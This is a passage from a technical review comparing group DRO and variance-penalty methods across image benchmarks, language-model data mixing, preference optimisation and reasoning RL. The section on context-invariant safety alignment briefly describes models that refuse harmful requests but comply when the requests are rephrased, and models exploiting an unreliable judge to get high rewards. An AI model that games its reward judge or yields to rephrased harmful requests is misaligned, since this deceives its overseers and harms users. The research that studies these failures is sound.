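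Xie and colleagues used the same suite but scored each model by its accuracy in the worst of the four environments, including the three it had trained on. On PACS, this accuracy averaged 86.2% for ERM, 86.7% for group DRO and 87.0% for RVP. On VLCS, the averages were 72.9%, 72.6% and 73.1%, in the same order. These differences are within the noise, since accuracy had a standard deviation of up to 3.3 points across ten repeats of the same PACS experiment. All the figures are optimistic because they record the best accuracy at any time during 5,000 training steps.

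V-REx's average accuracy on PACS fell as the penalty grew, from 86.9% at $\beta=1$ to 86.0% at $\beta=10$ and 84.3% at $\beta=100$. The last figure is about two points below ERM, although $\beta=100$ is enough to make an ideal network classify by shape on Colored MNIST.

### New features or new correlations

A network that has seen photographs, paintings and cartoons may never have met anything like a sketch. In Colored MNIST, by contrast, the colours are familiar and only their relation to the label changes. Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, measured these two kinds of change separately, as *diversity shift* and *correlation shift*. Let $z$ stand for the features that don't determine the label, with density $p$ in training and $q$ in testing. Then

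$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal S}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal T}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\,\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

The set $\mathcal S$ contains the feature values that occur in only one of the two environments, and $\mathcal T$ contains those that occur in both. Both measures lie between 0 and 1. If colour matches the label in 10% of pictures in one environment and 90% in the other, the correlation shift is 0.8 and the diversity shift is 0.

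To estimate the measures, Ye and colleagues trained a network to classify labelled examples as coming from the training or the test environment, then compared the densities of its learned features. For the Colored MNIST pair just described, the estimated correlation shift was 0.67, and it fell to zero as the two environments became alike. Giving the test digits a new colour, blue, raised the estimated diversity shift to 0.93. The method needs examples from the test environment, so a hospital can't use it to predict which kind of shift to expect.

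Neither objective directly prepares a model for diversity shift. If no training environment contains sketches, no weighted mixture of those environments does either. Training may still help indirectly, for example by leading the network to use outlines instead of texture.

Ye and colleagues then compared 16 methods on seven datasets, mostly using ResNet-18, a small pretrained network. They tried 20 random settings for each method and dataset, and repeated the search three times. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

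| Dataset | Main shift | Source of validation data | ERM | Group DRO | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | Training environments | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 80.4 ± 0.3 | 81.8 ± 0.1 |
| OfficeHome | Diversity | Training environments | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 63.2 ± 0.2 | 63.5 ± 0.1 |
| Terra Incognita | Diversity | Training environments | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 36.8 ± 1.1 | 40.7 ± 0.7 |
| Camelyon17 (tumour detection) | Diversity | A separate environment | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 95.2 ± 0.2 | 94.1 ± 0.3 |
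| Colored MNIST | Correlation | Test environment | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 32.5 ± 0.2 | 56.3 ± 1.9 |
| CelebA, modified | Correlation | Test environment | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 87.3 ± 0.2 |
| NICO (animals and vehicles) | Correlation | A separate environment | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 71.0 ± 0.4 | 71.5 ± 2.3 |

In this benchmark, a method gained one point for each dataset where its accuracy was above ERM's standard error band and lost one for each where it was below. Group DRO and V-REx both scored −1 on the diversity datasets and +1 on the correlation datasets. Each earned its +1 on Colored MNIST alone, so the scores are weak evidence that either method suits correlation shift in general. The score also doesn't reflect the size of the gain on that dataset, which was 26.4 points for V-REx and 2.6 for group DRO. On photographs with correlation shift, ERM, group DRO and V-REx were within about a point of each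 other.

### Why constructed datasets give a different picture

The environments in natural datasets usually correspond to a picture's source or style. Unlike the groups in Waterbirds, they don't separate the examples that follow a shortcut from those that break it. Group DRO may give the most weight to a wildlife camera simply because its pictures are the darkest or blurriest.

The results on wildlife cameras fit this explanation. On Terra Incognita, group DRO was 2.9 points behind ERM in Eastwood and colleagues' comparison and 5.8 points behind in Ye and colleagues'. In the earlier EQRM comparison on iWildCam, a WILDS dataset with 243 training cameras, the mean test risk was 1.31 for ERM, 1.73 for group DRO and 0.98 for EQRM with $\alpha=0.9$. Group DRO did slightly better than ERM at the 75th percentile of risk across test cameras, with 2.18 compared with 2.25.

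Most benchmarks have too few environments to estimate a variance or a maximum well. If a predictor's risks in different environments are independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimated variance is as large as the variance itself with three training environments, and about 9% of it with 243. With few environments, the largest training risk is also a poor guide to how high the risk could be in a new one. Suppose the new environment comes from the same population as the $m$ training environments. The chance that a fixed predictor has a higher risk there than in any training environment is $1/(m+1)$, or 25% for three. The chance is usually higher for a predictor trained on those three environments.

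Model selection also complicates the comparison, as it did on Colored MNIST. Ye and colleagues selected models using test data on both Colored MNIST and CelebA, which shows what an objective can achieve under ideal tuning. DomainBed's usual rule uses only the training environments, which is closer to what a hospital could do before deployment. The choice of rule doesn't fully explain the results, since V-REx gained nothing on CelebA even when test data was used for selection.

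Averages can also hide the failures that these methods are supposed to prevent. Eastwood and colleagues show this with OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset for predicting the properties of molecules, with 44,930 training environments and 43,793 test environments. ERM had a slightly lower mean test risk than EQRM with $\alpha=0.99$ (0.051 versus 0.053), but its risk in the worst test environment was more than twice as high (16.04 versus 7.16). An environment contains only 3.6 molecules on average, so a worst-case figure may depend on one or two of them. The 99th percentile is more reliable, and there the difference was small (0.49 for ERM and 0.46 for EQRM). The DomainBed datasets have only four or six environments each, too few for a meaningful comparison of tails.

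### Recent tests on pretrained models

Researchers were still running tests with known groups in 2026, but most of these tests no longer include variance penalties. Gourabathina and colleagues compared their method with 24 others on seven datasets, using a pretrained ResNet-50 for images, the pretrained language model BERT for text and a smaller network for hospital records. Their baselines included group DRO, CVaR and Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM), but not the variance penalty V-REx.

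IRM did poorly on GRACE, an international registry of patients with heart attacks and related conditions. When no group labels were available for training or validation, its worst-group accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 93.3% for ERM. ERM's average accuracy was already 95.1%, which left little room for any method to improve.

Group DRO remains a common baseline, though some comparisons, including the one by Garg and colleagues, take its scores from earlier papers. In that comparison, group DRO reaches 90.7% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, while last-layer retraining reaches 92.1% and 86.9%. Neither method is clearly better, but retraining needs far fewer group labels.

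### Choosing the text for a language model

Developers of language models must decide how much of the training text should come from web pages, books, code and other sources. They can use group DRO to set these proportions, treating each source, or *domain*, as a group. This use has little to do with protecting a disadvantaged group.

The best-known method of this kind is DoReMi, from 2023. *Data Mixing Agent* (2025) and *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) describe how it works:

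1. Train a reference model on an initial mixture of domains.
2. Train a second model, the proxy, with group DRO. The objective is the largest excess loss, where a domain's excess loss is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's.
3. Use the resulting domain weights to choose the training data for the final model.

Subtracting the baseline matters because some text is harder to predict than other text. Thudi and Maddison's result implies that group DRO on the raw losses would favour the hardest mixture, which for language could be mostly near-random text. DoReMi subtracts the loss of a trained reference model, not the true noise floor, so its weights depend on how well that model learned each domain.

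*Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* criticizes this direct optimization of the weights. Language models are often trained on each text only once, and the noisy losses from a single pass can make the weights oscillate. Finding a stable mixture may then require training on a large part of the corpus, which takes a lot of compute.

*Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron* (2026) tests a more stable rule for updating domain weights on Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B, a model cut down from 7 billion parameters to 1.3 billion. The experiment continues the model's training on RedPajama, a public text collection, and changes only this rule. The paper measures unweighted average accuracy across tasks, not accuracy in the worst domain, and describes the experiment as preliminary.

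*GRAPE* (2025) applies group DRO with the model's target tasks as the groups. It gives more weight to the tasks that are improving most slowly, then adjusts the domains to help them. The paper reports better results than existing methods on reasoning tasks and multilingual text.

How developers divide the text into domains also affects the result. According to *Data Mixing Agent*, most early methods used each document's source as its domain, and newer ways of defining domains have given better models. This is consistent with results on images, where how well group DRO works depends largely on the choice of groups.

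### Learning from the preferences of different people

After pretraining, developers usually train a language model on pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does this by raising the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. If most of the annotators come from one population, the average loss can be low even though the model serves other populations badly.

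*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) replaces the average loss with the worst group's loss. A group here is a set of comparisons from people with similar preferences. As *FairPO* (2025) explains, the method raises the weights of groups with higher current losses, much as Sagawa and colleagues' algorithm does. (Its abbreviation, GRPO, is also the abbreviation of group relative policy optimization, an unrelated method that appears below.)

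The survey *RLHF* (2025) reports that a worst-group version of DPO narrowed the loss gap between the best and worst demographic groups by 34%, while its average win rate stayed the same. Part of the narrowing could come from the best group doing worse.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) pursues equality more directly by adding penalties to DPO and similar methods to make the margins between preferred and rejected answers consistent across groups. Like a variance penalty, these penalties can reward a smaller margin in a group that already does well.

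### Difficulty as a group

Reinforcement learning for mathematical reasoning provides the most detailed recent results. The standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has a model attempt each problem several times and reinforces the attempts that score above that problem's average. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, added group DRO to it, with problems of similar difficulty as groups:

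1. For each problem, keep track of how often at least one of eight attempts is correct.
2. Sort the problems into bins by this success rate. A problem changes bins as the model improves.
3. Keep a running average of the loss in each bin, and let the bin's weight grow exponentially with it.
4. Scale the training updates from each problem by its bin's weight.

A second method changes the number of attempts per problem instead of the weights, keeping the overall average at four. More attempts reduce the noise in the training updates. Panaganti and colleagues show that, under a simplified model of this noise, the best number of attempts is proportional to the square root of a bin's variance, so a bin with four times the variance should get twice as many attempts.

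Three Qwen3 base models were trained on about 14,100 problems. The table gives the percentage of benchmark problems solved in at least one of eight attempts.

| Model size | GRPO | With adjusted weights | With adjusted numbers of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 50.7 | 55.7 | 56.1 |
| 4 billion parameters | 56.3 | 63.7 | 62.3 |
| 8 billion parameters | 62.0 | 67.6 | 67.8 |

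The gains are between 5 and 7.4 percentage points, but each figure comes from the best checkpoint of its run and measures overall performance, not the worst group's. In a smaller experiment on the MATH benchmark, single-attempt accuracy in the worst group was 33.9% with GRPO, 37.7% with an earlier form of group DRO and 39.6% with the new method. The earlier form concentrated its weight on about 12 groups, while the new method spread it over about 24.

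These results are weaker evidence of worst-case protection than the method's name suggests. Adjusting the number of attempts worked about as well as adjusting the weights, so much of the benefit may come from putting less effort into problems the model can already solve. The loss used to set the weights also isn't an error rate. GRPO standardizes the scores for each problem, so before an update changes the model, the score-dependent part of the loss averages zero for both easy and hard problems.

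The exponential weights also have a close connection to variance penalties. Panaganti and colleagues show that they correspond to a smooth version of the maximum. Up to a constant, and with $m$ groups, it is

$$\frac1\eta\log\Big(\frac1m\sum_{e=1}^m e^{\eta R_e}\Big)\;\approx\;\bar R+\frac{\eta}{2}s^2\quad\text{for small }\eta.$$

The approximation on the right is a standard expansion and matches the V-REx objective with $\beta=\eta/2$. For the four risks 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.35 and $\eta=1$, the left side is 0.2045 and the right side is 0.2044. Group DRO softened with a small $\eta$ is therefore nearly the same as a small variance penalty. As $\eta$ grows, the left side approaches the largest risk, and its weights never become negative.

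### Variance penalties in language models

Researchers have also tried explicit variance penalties in language models, though less often. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, added one to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. They had no group labels, so they trained a classifier to divide the model's answers into two groups whose average rewards differed as much as possible. They then trained the language model to maximize its average reward minus a multiple of the variance in average reward between the groups.

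They report better and more stable results than with PPO, the standard algorithm, for a general assistant and for summarization. But the classifier separates examples by any difference in reward, so its groups may only reflect that some prompts are harder than others. Equal rewards across such groups are not evidence that the model has stopped using shortcuts. The method also adjusts how far the model may move from its starting point in each group, so the variance penalty isn't the only possible cause of the improvement.

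Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, write out the V-REx objective for a related problem, in which a model may refuse a harmful request in plain words but comply when a user rephrases it. Their environments are different versions of the same request, such as a multiple-choice question, which a program can check, and an open-ended prompt, which usually needs another model as judge. They argue that V-REx may close the gap between versions by making the model worse at the multiple-choice one.

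This lowers the full objective only if the penalty coefficient $\beta$ is large enough to make the easier version's gradient weight negative. With risks of 0.1 on the multiple-choice version and 0.4 on the open-ended one, $\beta$ would have to exceed 1/0.3, or about 3.3.

Wang and colleagues' alternative treats the checkable version as an anchor. For every other version $c$, it penalizes

$$\big(R_c-R_{\text{anchor}}\big)^2,$$

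and treats $R_{\text{anchor}}$ as a constant when computing the gradient. The penalty therefore never directly rewards a higher risk on the anchor, although an update for one version can still affect another through shared parameters. If an open-ended version has a lower risk than the anchor, the penalty pushes that risk up. Wang and colleagues intend this, because they interpret an unusually high reward from an unreliable judge as a sign that the model is exploiting the judge. Across tests of safety, moral reasoning and mathematics, they report a 12.71% gain in accuracy on groups of related prompts and a 33.49% gain in consistency on unfamiliar ones.

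This reasoning changes the usual objection to levelling down. Raising risk in the easier environment is a loss when risk measures real errors, but if it comes from a reward model that can be fooled, a lower score may mean a better answer. A variance penalty doesn't distinguish these cases, so it needs something like the anchor to identify the trustworthy measurements.

*RVPO* (2026) applies a variance penalty across objectives instead of environments. It scores each answer on several criteria and penalizes differences between the scores, so that a high score on one criterion can't make up for neglecting another. On medical questions from the HealthBench benchmark, the performance of a 7-billion-parameter model rose and fell irregularly as $\beta$ changed, though part of this may be noise because each setting had only one training run. The paper also considers a smooth minimum of the scores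 and notes that, unlike this alternative, the variance penalty grows without limit as the scores move apart.

No one seems to have directly compared group DRO with a variance penalty on the same language model yet. Such a comparison would need fixed groups, equal tuning for both methods and separate results for each group, preferably on prompts from groups absent from training.
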